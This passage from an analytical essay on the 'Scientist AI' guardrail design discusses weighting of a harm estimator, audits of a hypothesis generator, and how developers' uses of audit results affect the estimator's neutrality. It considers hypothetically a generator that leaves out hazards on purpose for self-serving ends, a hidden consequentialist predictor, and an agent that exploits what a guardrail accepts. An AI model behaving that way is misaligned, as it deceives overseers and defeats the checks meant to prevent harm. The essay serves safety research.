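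Doubling the weight of the whole question, whether or not harm occurs, leaves the best answer at 3.35%. A network of limited size may become more accurate about servers and less accurate about something else, but this weighting doesn't favor a higher or lower estimate. The paper's safety requirement is of this kind. It also requires the weights to stay the same under the shuffles that define consequence invariance, which designers could easily overlook. If a question about one future gets extra weight, the questions about the futures that a shuffle swaps with it must get the same extra weight, even if those futures are harmless. Weights based only on the severity of harm could break this rule.

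Selecting hypotheses in proportion to weight × harm affects only which hypotheses the auditor examines. It creates no preference in the estimator as long as training either excludes the audit results or uses them in a way that leaves the correct answers unchanged.

### What developers can do with the results

If an audit finds that the generator missed Refrigeration, the developers could use the finding in several ways, some of which threaten the estimator's neutrality more than others. The table draws on the paper's rules, but the paper doesn't discuss audits for missing hypotheses.

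| Use of the finding | What it changes | Risk to neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Whether and where the company uses the guardrail | Low, unless developers choose among many training runs by their audit scores |
| Search | The hypotheses the estimator has to weigh | Low, if the estimator's probabilities are consistent |
| New data | The evidence in the next training run | Low, if the data also include checks that found nothing |
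| Weight on questions | Where the estimator is most accurate | Moderate, because the weights have to respect the shuffles |
| Weight on harmful answers | The estimates themselves | High, because it creates a preference |

Developers may be tempted to train several Predictors and keep the one with the best audit score. If the score is decision-weighted, it measures the expected harm from a Predictor's decisions, so selecting on it would break the paper's rule against choosing a Predictor by the consequences of using it. Selecting on the accuracy of a Predictor's harm estimates would be easier to defend. A few such choices need not ruin the safety argument, because picking one of 20 independent runs can multiply the chance of a dangerous Predictor by at most 20, whatever the score measures. There is no such simple limit for thousands of training updates based on the same score.

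An audit fits the Scientist AI design best when it adds hypotheses to the search. A consistent estimator gives a new hypothesis only as much weight as the evidence supports. If the evidence supported a weight of 0.01% for Refrigeration, adding it would raise the estimated probability of harm by less than 0.01 percentage points. An auditor can therefore propose frightening hypotheses without making the guardrail much more cautious than the evidence warrants.

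Developers may also want to train the generator to find more of these hypotheses. Under the paper's rule for tools, developers should reward a learned component that chooses tools for improving predictions, not for making events turn out a certain way. By the same logic, they should reward the generator for hypotheses that bring estimates closer to the correct ones. If they rewarded it for every refusal, it would learn to propose whatever hypotheses raise the estimated probability of harm.

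New data can improve the posterior itself. The company can add the technician's report on the cable to the next training run as an ordinary record. But if it keeps only the reports that reveal a hidden connection and discards the 99 that don't, the next Predictor may predict that most old servers run something vital.

### Accidental and purposeful omissions

An omission is accidental if it results from sparse data, limited computing power or a poor search. It is purposeful if the system leaves out a hazard because of the effects of leaving it out. Either kind makes the estimate of harm too low, and adding the missing hypothesis corrects it, but a purposeful omission is also a reason to distrust everything else the generator proposes.

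The safety theorem mainly addresses purposeful errors in the Predictor. The forum post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* gives a reason to worry that training favours them. According to a commenter's summary, the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than sets of simple rules. If that is right, C_bad could be large even though training never rewards consequences. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden optimizer would still need many coordinated errors to cause harm, and that training penalizes those errors. How much protection this gives depends on the size of the penalty, as it does for accidental omissions.

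The generator needs separate attention because Fornasiere and colleagues allow it to be self-serving. The estimator can reject a self-serving argument, but it may not detect when the generator omits a hypothesis for self-serving reasons. It would be safer to train the generator, like the estimator, without regard to consequences, and to give the estimator hypotheses from other sources.

Auditors can look for signs that omissions are purposeful by comparing two groups of hazards that are equally rare, complicated and well documented, but differ in who would gain if the guardrail overlooked them. Accidental omissions should be about equally common in both groups. If the generator misses 30 of 100 hazards in one group and 12 of 100 in the other, chance alone would produce a difference that large in only about 2 of 1,000 comparisons. But the cause might still be the training text, since companies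 write less about dangers that embarrass them. The result would justify closer investigation but would not prove that the generator has a goal.

An accidental omission can also have effects that look purposeful. A commenter on a forum post about the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues argues that even a system with no hidden goals can behave as if it had lasting ones wherever its model of the world fails to match reality. A guardrail that always overlooks cooling systems will keep accepting shutdowns that spoil medicines, as though it favoured them. If an agent keeps proposing whatever the guardrail accepts, these shutdowns will become more frequent, although neither system intends the harm.
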